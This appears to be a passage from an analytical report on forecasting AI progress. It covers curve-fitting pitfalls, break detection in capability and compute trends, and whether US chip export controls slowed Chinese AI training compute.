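In 1956, Hubbert forecast that American oil production would peak around 1970. It did, though shale drilling later lifted production above that level. His forecast for world oil production failed.

The relevant ceiling is the amount that companies can extract at an acceptable cost, not the finite amount in the ground, and it changes with prices and technology. Suppose companies have extracted 40% of that amount so far, and the growth rate r is 5% a year. If the ceiling stays fixed, a logistic curve will reach its inflection point, where production peaks, in ln(0.6/0.4)/0.05, or about eight years.

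Now suppose that new fields and better drilling raise the ceiling by 3% a year. The total extracted also grows by 3% a year, since 0.05 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.03, so it stays at 40% of the ceiling. A forecaster who repeats the calculation every year, with the correct ceiling for that year, will always predict a peak eight years away. The error comes from assuming that the ceiling will stay fixed, so more precise data would not help.

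Forecasts of scarcity can also help raise the ceiling, because oil companies that expect higher prices have more reason to search for new fields and develop expensive ones. Sandberg and colleagues note that not all peak-oil predictions relied on a fitted S-curve, so curve fitting can't explain all the failures. Anyone who treated the oil recoverable at the time as a fixed total could have made the same mistake.

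### Which AI series offers the best match

The table compares these domains with three AI series on five conditions that affect how well a growth curve can forecast.

| Series | Is the ceiling known independently? | Observations and comparable cases | Is the mechanism known? | How soon does an intervention show? | Do people react to forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic wave | Only the population limit, often far too high | Daily counts, many countries and waves | Infection yes, behaviour less so | About two weeks | Yes, within days or weeks |
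| Consumer product | Sometimes, as with televisions | 14 to 35 values, many similar products | Roughly | Depends on the measure | Yes, through prices and new models |
| Oil | No, the recoverable amount changes | Decades of data, many regions | Geology better than technology and prices | Often years | Yes, through investment |
| AI chips | For a year or two, from factory and power capacity | Quarterly sales, several countries | Yes, deliveries add to a stock | At once in deliveries, gradually in the stock | Yes, buyers can order early |
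| Training compute | Only under a legal limit | A few frontier models a year, with rough estimates | Partly, since developers choose how to use their chips | Months | Yes, developers can reallocate chips |
| AI capability | No | A record every few months, hardly any comparable interventions | Only in part | About a year after a change in chip deliveries | Yes, through new methods and release dates |

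AI chips are the best candidate, especially deliveries to a single country. Export controls directly affect these deliveries. The stock of chips is the sum of past deliveries, minus chips that have worn out or that owners have retired. Countries under different rules also provide some comparison, though far less than the many regions and waves of an epidemic.

The size of the effect matters too. In the earlier example, a control halved a country's chip deliveries for a year. If a forecaster already knows the underlying trend, they can measure how far observations before and after the control lie from it. The table shows how many observations they need both before and after the control for the difference to reach two standard errors, if the errors are independent.

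| Series | Effect | Error of one observation | Observations needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries per quarter | −50% | 20% (assumed standard deviation) | 1 |
| Training compute | −25% | Factor of 5.4 across a 90% interval | 26 |
| Time horizon | One month of progress | Factor of two in either direction | 34 |

The error for training compute is the one Epoch gives for GPT-4, and the error for the time horizon is METR's estimate of the effect of task choice. With a new record every three months, collecting 34 observations would take eight and a half years. The wait would be shorter if the control stayed in force, because the gap would keep widening. Quarterly deliveries could reveal the change much sooner, since even with an error of 40%, three quarterly figures from before the change and three from after would be enough.

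Chip deliveries also let a forecaster use delays, as Dehning and colleagues did on 1 April when they predicted a change that had already begun but had not yet appeared in the case reports. Chips that fail to arrive this quarter can't be part of next year's training runs, so a forecaster who sees deliveries drop can predict a smaller stock. If the country has been through an earlier round of controls, the forecaster can use the measured effect of that round as a starting estimate for the next one.

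The series is harder to interpret when buyers expect a control. Suppose a country normally receives 100,000 chips a quarter, and buyers learn that a control will halve this from the next quarter, so they bring forward 30,000 chips. Deliveries fall from 130,000 to 20,000, an apparent drop of 85%, although the control cut supply by only 50%. The two quarters still total 150,000, as they would have without the rush. A forecaster should therefore fit the cumulative total, or leave out the quarters on either side of the start date. Smuggled chips are a worse problem, because they may not appear in the sales figures.

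Existing factories and power stations limit chip supply until companies can build more, and high demand gives companies a reason to build. For the next one or two years, a forecaster can use construction plans to set a ceiling for each date. Using today's plans to set a ceiling ten years ahead would repeat the mistake of peak-oil forecasts, because it would leave out capacity that companies have not yet planned.

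Training compute fits less well because developers decide how to divide their chips. A developer that normally uses 30% of its chips for its largest run could raise this to 40%. It could then do a run of the same size with 25% fewer chips, and the control would not change the training compute series. The developer would have fewer chips left for other work, such as smaller experiments or serving customers. A legal limit on the size of a run fits better because the ceiling is written in the law.

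Sparse data and the lack of a known equation for growth, not the delay alone, rule out the epidemic approach for capability. Measured in doublings, the delay is shorter than it was in Germany, since a year is only three doublings of the time horizon and two weeks was between five and six doublings of German infections at the original rate. But Germany published 14 daily counts in those two weeks, while the AI frontier produces about four records in a year. Epidemiologists also knew how infections lead to further infections, whereas no comparable equation links chips to capability, which also depends on algorithms. A growth curve fitted to capability scores after an intervention therefore lacks both the dense data that helped with the German restrictions and the completed histories that helped Dell.

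## Finding a break and testing whether it improves the forecast

New capability records are so few that a bend in the trend can easily be noise. A forecaster who suspects a break has to estimate its date and size, then check that a curve with the break predicts later records better than a curve without one. The 2024 acceleration is a convenient example because newer records are now available to test both curves. It probably came from a change in training methods rather than a policy, but the same statistical methods apply to either cause.

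### Searching for the date

Segmented regression fits a straight line on each side of a break. If s is the date of the break, the model is

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − s)

Before s, the last term is zero and the slope is b. After s, the slope is b + c, and the two lines meet at s. The forecaster tries many candidate dates, fits a, b and c by least squares for each one, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

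Epoch AI looked for a break in the ECI trend using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It tried 5,000 candidate dates, and a break on 8 April 2024 gave the smallest error. The slope after that date is 1.85 times the slope before it, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. For METR's time horizon, Epoch reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

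A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c could be zero. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, therefore adds a penalty for extra parameters:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters. A lower score is better. With 17 points, each parameter adds 2.8 to the score. The broken line has two more parameters than the straight one, c and s, but it reduces the squared errors by 42%, which lowers the first term by 9.2. The BIC falls from 50.4 to 47.0. If both models seemed equally plausible beforehand, this drop would make the broken line between five and six times as likely as the straight one.

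A bootstrap measures how uncertain the estimates are. It draws models at random from the data, with replacement, until it has a new data set of the same size, then repeats the whole search, including the choice of date. In Epoch AI's bootstrap, the 90% intervals for the slopes are 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. The acceleration ranges from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break date from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. A bootstrap that kept the date at 8 April 2024 would leave out the uncertainty about the date and make the slopes look more certain than they are.

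### Why the search exaggerates the evidence

The search selected 8 April 2024 because that date gave the largest improvement. An ordinary t-test on the 17 records gives the change in slope a t-value of 3.2. If the date had been fixed in advance, a straight trend with random noise would produce a value that large only about 0.7% of the time. Because the search tried 5,000 candidate dates, the true figure is higher. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so the candidates amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, though certainly more than one. If they amounted to five, the true figure would be about 3.5%.

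The BIC has the same weakness, because it penalizes the break date as if it were an ordinary parameter. If there was no break, the date is not identifiable, and the search can put the bend wherever the noise resembles one. The forecaster can correct for this by simulating many straight trends with the same release dates and scatter, running the full search on each, and counting how often the BIC falls by 3.4 or more.

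Epoch AI instead resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, and the broken line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. This measures how stable the result is, not how often a straight trend would produce a false break. A typical resample contains only about 11 different models, and the BIC counts repeated models as new evidence, which probably favours the more complicated broken line.

A forecaster can avoid searching for a break date by taking one from outside the data. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) mentions a test that Chow devised in 1960 for breaks at a known date. An export control has a published date, so the forecaster can add the expected lag, write down the resulting date before looking at the series, and test only that date.

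### Breaks near the end of the data

A search for a break needs data on both sides of a candidate date, so it has to exclude dates near either end. Epoch AI considered only dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so it could not have found a break after the summer of 2025, although the data ran to December. In their simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann required at least ten observations between breaks. The ECI frontier had 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026, and at that pace ten records take about a year and a half. A search with that minimum would find no break at the date of a year-old policy, however strong the policy's effect.

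Allowing shorter segments doesn't help much, because a line through only two points after the break fits them perfectly, and an error in either point becomes an error in the forecast.

Searches also tend to date late breaks too early. When Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, the average estimate placed it after the 62nd. A forecaster who made the same error with an AI series would conclude that the trend changed before the policy began, and might wrongly rule out the policy as a cause.

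### April or September 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. That is more than three weeks after the 90% interval for the ECI's break ends, so the release and the break coincide only roughly, as Epoch says.

The early date may be an artifact of the model. Segmented regression with lines that must meet can't represent a sudden jump, so it makes the trend steepen before the jump happens. If the lines needn't meet, and the second begins with the models of 12 September, the same 17 records give slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between the lines. The sum of squared errors is 4% lower than with the April bend, for the same number of parameters. That difference is too small to show whether the trend bent in April or jumped and changed slope in September.

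Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more continuous than a method with one breakpoint assumes.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. A 40% acceleration would cut the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to five, but METR's researchers suspected that it had fallen to four. For the ECI, the estimate depends on where the earlier trend starts. Epoch AI's later analysis, which leaves out models from before 2023, finds a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models, more than twice the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

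### Backtests of eight curves

A break that improves the fit to old data can still make the forecast worse. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves by their errors on data they had not yet seen:

| Curve | Equation for capability | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change slope |
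| Piecewise line | One line or two, chosen by BIC | Can change slope once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The researchers applied the curves to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. They built the last two with essentially the same S-shaped equation as the ECI. The mathematics index combines results on easier tests, such as MATH Level 5, with results on FrontierMath's research-level problems.

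The backtests used an expanding window. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later AI models. They then added one observation to the training data and repeated this until the data ran out. The first windows ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score was the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, over the six months after each window. The researchers chose six months in advance as a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and leaving enough data to score.

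The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The single trend line did best on WeirdML, where early data were scarce. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not targeted that benchmark's restricted setting.

To test how stable each ranking was, the researchers left out one observation, or one block of days, at a time. They counted any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best performers. Several accelerating curves did well on each of the three metrics, so the study supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its shape or an exact growth rate.

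The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. In June 2024, no forecaster could have drawn a line for reasoning models, because there weren't any. The backtest hid the later scores, but the researchers already knew that these models would matter. The label is also imprecise, because developers began using more computing power on each answer and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) at about the same time.

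Revised data can introduce another kind of hindsight into a backtest. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes, the set of results behind the ECI grows over time, so a model's score in today's table may depend partly on models that came later. A strict backtest would use the table as it stood on each forecast date.

None of the eight curves levels off. The researchers constrained the last five to either speed up or stay straight. The reasoning split and the piecewise line could slow down, but both continue in a straight line afterwards. The study can therefore show that an accelerating curve beat a straight one, but it did not test a logistic curve.

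Adding a logistic curve might not have settled much. An exponential and a logistic curve that both start at 5% of the logistic's ceiling, with a doubling time of four months, are only 8% apart after six months.

### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann show that discarding all the data from before a break doesn't always give the best forecast. Including those data biases the forecast towards the old trend, but a forecast based on only a few recent points depends heavily on the errors in those points.

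In the simplest case they analyse, one fluctuating quantity predicts another, and the strength of the relationship changes at the break. Beyond the noise that nobody can predict, the mean squared forecast error is

Δ² · v₁(v₁ + 2) / (v(v + 2)) + 1/(v − 2)

in units of the noise's variance. Here v₁ is the number of older observations kept, v is the total number used, and Δ is the typical effect of the break on the prediction, divided by the noise's standard deviation. The first part comes from the bias and grows as v₁ rises. The second comes from having limited data and shrinks.

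With five observations after the break and a Δ of 0.5, keeping eight older observations is best and cuts this extra error from 0.33 to 0.19. If Δ is 1, only one is worth keeping, and if Δ is 2, none is. These counts don't carry over to a trend in time, where the effect of an error in the slope grows the further ahead the forecast goes. In general, old data help most when the break is small, there are few new observations, and the new observations are noisier than the old ones. METR's series meets the last two conditions after any recent break.

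METR's older values, as tabulated by Epoch AI, show how much a single model can change an estimate from a short window. A line through the logarithms of the 15 record horizons from 2019 to November 2025 gives a doubling time of 6.2 months, and leaving out the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, changes this by about 0.1 months. A line through only the seven records from 2025 gives 4.9 months, or 6.2 without Opus 4.5. The estimate from the short window may still be closer to the current pace.

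The start date matters even more for the forecast. METR's expanded edition of January 2026 gives doubling times for three starting years. The table shows projections using each doubling time, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assuming a 40-hour working week.

| Models used | Doubling time | Reaches a working week | Horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | January 2027 | 44 hours |
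| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2026 | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | July 2026 | 206 hours |

After one year the highest forecast is almost five times the lowest, although all three use the same measurements for the newest models.

Pesaran and Timmermann compare several ways to decide how much past data to use. In cross-validation, the forecaster holds back the latest observations, tries many start dates for the remaining data and keeps the one that predicts the held-back observations best. Another method averages the forecasts from many start dates. In their simulations, estimating the break's date and using only later data generally worked well for large breaks. For a small break in the predictor's effect, averaging over all start dates without estimating the break's date worked better.

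The geometric mean of the three forecasts for February 2027 is 91 hours. Cross-validation is hard to use here because there are only 17 ECI records, and holding back a quarter of them would leave about four for testing. The simulations also held back a quarter, but they had 100 to 200 observations.

All these methods assume that no new break occurs between the last observation and the forecast date. If a government is about to impose a compute limit, choosing the best window of past data won't account for the limit's effect on growth.

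### The line in 2026

Records from 2026 test the ECI's break more fairly than any backtest, because they came out after the fit. The table extends two lines fitted to the 17 records up to November 2025, one straight and one with a bend in April 2024, and compares them with the scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition.

| Record | Actual ECI | Straight line | Line with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
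| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 |

The root mean square error is 5.0 points for the straight line and 0.9 for the line with a break. The later edition had revised the records since September 2024 by up to 1.2 points, which is too little to explain the difference. Allowing a break improved this forecast. The exact date of the break matters less, since separate lines split at September 2024 would have had an error of about 1.5 points.

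After Claude Fable 5, no model set a record for the rest of the summer. Epoch AI had fitted a line to the 13 reasoning-model records up to June and calculated a 90% prediction interval for the next record. By 27 August the line had reached 165.0, with an interval from 161.7 to 170.5. The existing record of 162.5 was near the bottom of this interval. By 17 September the lower limit had risen to 162.5, so another few weeks without a record would have been a warning sign.

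The ECI had moved again by November, with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places. A record set on 19 November would have to score about 168 to be on the old line, and any score from 164.7 to 174.4 would fall within the interval. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the ECI switched to a Bayesian model on 4 November, so a forecaster who compares new scores with the old line could mistake a change of method for a change of pace. The forecaster first has to refit the line to the whole series on the new scale.

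The time horizon also seems to have kept growing at its faster pace. Before the end of 2026, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish tasks about a working week long, a length the trend since 2019 would not have reached until January 2027. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ECI because the report is second-hand and the 12-hour starting value is very uncertain.

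Checking whether new records stay inside the prediction interval is also a weak test of whether an intervention has worked. If ECI growth had slowed in June 2026 to its pace before reasoning models, about 6 points a year, new records could have stayed within the interval until the second half of November. A three-month pause would have lowered a mid-November record by 3.5 points, to just above the lower limit, while a six-month pause would have put it well below that limit.

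## Deciding whether an intervention caused the break: chip export controls and Chinese training compute

A trend can slow after a policy without the policy being the cause. American controls on chip exports to China are a good case for testing causation because Epoch AI has estimated training compute for both Chinese and non-Chinese models. To attribute a break to the controls, a forecaster needs a date fixed before looking at the series, a forecast of what would have happened without the controls, a comparison series that the controls did not affect, and a mechanism whose lag fits the date.

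An interrupted time series analysis extends the old trend past the date of the policy and treats the gap between that extension and the later data as the effect. For the logarithm of a series, the equation is

ln y = a + bt + cD + d · D(t − s)

Here s is the policy's date plus the expected lag. D is 0 before s and 1 afterwards, so c measures a level shift and d a slope change. The main assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the policy, which fails if anything else changed the series at about the same time.

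Synthetic control builds the forecast from other series. If a country's compute before the policy moved like a mix of 60% of country A's and 40% of country B's, the same mix after the policy estimates what the country would have had without it. This assumes that the mix would have kept matching and that the policy did not affect A or B.

Countries other than the United States have too little AI compute to combine into a good comparison for China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% for all other countries. American developers aren't a clean comparison either, because the controls affect them too. When chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another buyer, so the controls may speed up the growth of American training compute while slowing China's. The difference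 between the two would then overstate China's loss.

### What China could buy under each rule

The controls of October 2022 left a large gap, although their date seems the obvious one to test. They covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of the links between chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with links of 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. Their arithmetic performance was about the same as that of the chips they replaced.

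ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts legal chip purchases in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100. The last column of this table divides the total for each period by the period's length.

| From | Change | Nvidia chips sold legally | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No general limit on AI chips | A100 | 31,000 |
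| October 2022 | US limits arithmetic performance and link speed | A800, H800 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 | US adds the A800 and H800 | H20 | 149,000 |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | Sales frozen | – |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction, China limits imports | H20 sales did not resume | – |
| Early 2026 | US allows the H200, China blocks it | None by 22 April | – |

The old trend in these purchases would not have continued even without the first controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls, and demand for AI chips surged worldwide in 2023. The result of an interrupted time series analysis would therefore be misleading, because it would attribute a fivefold increase in purchases to the controls.

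Comparing China with the rest of the world gives a more sensible answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, China's purchases would have risen from 155,000 H100-equivalents a year in the A800 and H800 period to about 490,000 in the H20 period, whose midpoint is 15 months later. Actual purchases were 69% lower. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in another 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, which would reduce the shortfall to 37%.

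This calculation is rough because it assumes Chinese demand would have kept pace with the world's. H100-equivalents also undervalue the H20, which has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but enough memory bandwidth to serve models to users very well. But for training, October 2023 looks like the first date when the rules cut supply sharply. H20 sales began in 2024. If developers need three months to install chips and four to train a model, as assumed earlier, the first affected models would have appeared in the second half of 2024.

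The later rows are harder to attribute to US policy. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes a significant loosening under the Trump administration, which licensed both the H20 and the H200 and agreed with Nvidia to share revenue. Chinese purchases did not recover. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that the US commerce secretary confirmed on 22 April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. A forecaster who correctly predicted the looser US rules but expected them to raise deliveries would have been wrong about the series.

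### The break of October 2021

Epoch AI analysed training compute using data up to 7 January 2025. It first selected models that were among the ten largest training runs in their group (Chinese or non-Chinese) at the time, then kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 models developed in China and 60 developed elsewhere. The best fit for the Chinese models had a break in October 2021, after which their training compute grew 2.9-fold a year. The best fit for the other models had no break, and their compute grew 4.8-fold a year. The gap between the two groups therefore widened by 66% a year after October 2021 and had grown about fivefold by January 2025.

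The break comes a year before the first general controls on AI chips. The United States had already taken narrower measures. From 2018 it urged the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and in 2019 it put Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, on a list of restricted companies. Neither measure convincingly explains a slowdown in 2021, when Chinese developers could still buy A100s. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

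Chinese developers catching up with the frontier could explain a break in 2021 without any policy. Epoch estimated that Chinese models, with training compute growing 2.9-fold a year, would need about two years to reach the level other models had reached in January 2025, which puts them about 8.4-fold behind. Removing the divergence since the break leaves them only about 1.6-fold behind in October 2021. Developers who copy a known method can scale up quickly until they approach the frontier, but then have to slow down. However, this doesn't explain why Chinese training compute then grew more slowly than everyone else's.

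The estimates also depend on the rules of the search. Epoch compared models by BIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters, but treated differences of less than 2 as ties. It settled ties by cross-validation, and picked the model with the fewest parameters if the cross-validation errors were within 5% of each other. Without the tie-break, the Chinese trend has a jump in April 2021 instead.

| Method | China, growth a year | Elsewhere, growth a year | Gap widens by |
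|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's full selection rule | 2.9-fold | 4.8-fold | 66% a year |
| Lowest BIC, no tie-break | 3.5-fold | 4.3-fold | 23% a year |
| Largest model only, since late 2021 | 3.1-fold | 4.2-fold | 35% a year |

Chinese training compute grows more slowly in every row, but the gap widens almost three times as fast in the first row as in the second. Epoch also required at least ten models on each side of a break and calls that number somewhat arbitrary. With a minimum of five, the non-Chinese trend has a break in late 2019, after which compute grows 4.4-fold a year.

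Both dates for the Chinese break precede the controls, but the controls could still have had an effect, because the search allowed at most one break. If growth slowed in 2021 as developers caught up and again in 2024 for lack of chips, the single line fitted after 2021 would average the two periods. The ten-model minimum also prevented the search from placing a break near the end of the data. The Chinese series has about seven models a year, so ten models take about 17 months if releases are evenly spread, and the latest date the search could have chosen is around August 2023, before the rule that cut supply sharply. Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations showed that searches of this kind also tend to date late breaks too early.

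Epoch ruled out downward jumps in advance because they were "not a plausible description of compute scaling at the frontier". This is reasonable for a ban on new sales, since chips already in China keep running, but not for a rule that suddenly cut Chinese developers off from foreign data centres, since their next runs might well be smaller than their last. Allowing downward jumps might not be enough to reveal that drop, because the data include a run only if it is among the ten largest so far, and much smaller runs would be left out. A test for an abrupt restriction therefore needs a series that can fall, such as the largest run in each quarter.

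A direct test would place the break in the second half of 2024 and use models released since, but the compute estimates for those models are still too rough. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than GPT-4 used two and a half years earlier. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 4 used 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 used 4.4 times as much, but Epoch labels all three figures speculative. The gap was 8.4-fold in January 2025, so the comparison with Grok 4 suggests that China has fallen much further behind, while the comparison with GPT-5 suggests that it has roughly halved the gap.

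### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend on whether they count smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out both and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. ChinaTalk's total includes both and equals about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted worldwide.

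The estimate for smuggling is especially uncertain, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch considered anything from 10% to 80% possible. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

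Smuggling is largely a response to the controls, so any estimate of what the controls achieved should include its effect. A forecaster should add smuggled chips to the supply series rather than remove their effect. The same applies to stockpiles that buyers built because they expected a rule. A worldwide boom in demand would have happened without the controls, so the forecaster has to remove its effect.

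The rules generally permit Chinese developers to rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use it for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That delay needn't matter if the whole run takes place inside one foreign data centre, although Chinese limits on sending data abroad might still be an obstacle. If developers do train abroad, the controls could sharply cut the number of chips in China and still have little effect on the compute Chinese developers use for training.

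The use of Chinese-made chips is partly an effect of the controls. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave its developers a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. So far these chips have been a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

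Efficiency gains are the hardest to classify. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training a model at GPT-4's level for $5.6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be accelerating China's progress by pushing engineers there to use limited computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the conclusion that the controls backfired. If scarcity caused the efficiency gains, they reduce the controls' net effect. If DeepSeek would have found the same methods with plenty of chips, the gains don't offset the computing power it lost to the controls. One country's records aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

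A developer that becomes efficient enough to train the same model with a third of the computing power may choose a smaller run, which looks like a shortage in the training compute series. The same efficiency gain hides a shortage in the capability series.

### Chips, training compute and capability

The case that the controls worked rests mainly on chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. These amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's intervals. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

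Not all of this gap is due to the controls, since Nvidia held 90% of the Chinese market before them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without the controls, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, probably bought many more, and likely become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The mechanism is convincing, but the size of the effect is a matter of judgement. Even actual output was uncertain. The article cites an American official's forecast of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025, while Epoch later estimated 800,000. Many of those contained foreign processors or memory, so the higher figure overstates what Chinese factories made on their own.

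Critics cite China's growing self-sufficiency in AI chips, which Eye on China puts at 41% in 2025, up from below 10% in 2020. This figure is the Chinese-made share of the chips China uses, so a control that cuts imports raises it even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before. The number of Chinese-made chips is better evidence, and it has also grown.

The evidence on capability supports the critics more strongly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors. On the ECI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Qwen3-Max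 145.3. At 14 points a year, that 8.7-point gap is about seven months of progress.

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. The 8.7-point gap on the ECI would be 5.6%, which also sounds like near parity, but that percentage isn't meaningful because the ECI's zero is arbitrary.

Measurements from 2026 differ on whether the gap between Chinese and American models is widening. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's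 own paper puts V4 about three to six months behind the frontier.

Even if forecasters agreed on the size of the capability gap, they could not infer the controls' effect from it. Epoch's comparison on the ECI starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier trend to extend. A small gap could also follow a large loss of compute. On Ho and colleagues' central estimates, a fivefold shortfall in training compute lowers capability by about 7 ECI points, or six months of progress. The slower divergence in the second row of the growth table would lower it by about half as much. A gap of seven months is therefore compatible with a severe shortage of training compute, but it could also have arisen without the controls.

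The controls may have done more to limit how widely Chinese companies can offer their models. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. Its founder said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle. DeepSeek could still be short of chips if the idle ones are in badly run state-owned data centres, but a count of the national stock would then overstate what the leading developers can use.

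| Series | Controls held China back | Controls did not hold China back | Main obstacle to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's computing power | Chinese production is growing | Beijing has also blocked imports since 2025 |
| Training compute | Slower growth than elsewhere | The slowdown began in 2021 | At most one break, and little data after 2023 |
| Capability | A lag of about seven months | Competitive models despite the controls | No ECI comparison from before 2023 |

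On this evidence, the controls on chips and chipmaking tools very probably reduced China's chip supply. They may well have slowed growth in its training compute from 2024, but the October 2021 break is not evidence that they did. Their effect on capability is too uncertain to use as a starting estimate for the effect of the next control.

The US controls on high-bandwidth memory, introduced in December 2024, offer a cleaner test because the date of their effect can be estimated in advance. AI processors need this memory to work at full speed, and Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units before the rule took effect, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, about two years after the controls were introduced. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips that year, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese-made memory.

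Epoch forecasts that with that memory alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, barely more than its output from all sources in 2026, while Nvidia's output roughly quadruples. If Huawei makes far more than 1 million, a forecaster should check for smuggled memory, chips that use slower memory, and faster growth at Chinese memory factories before concluding that the control failed.

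## Forecasting capability from a change in compute growth

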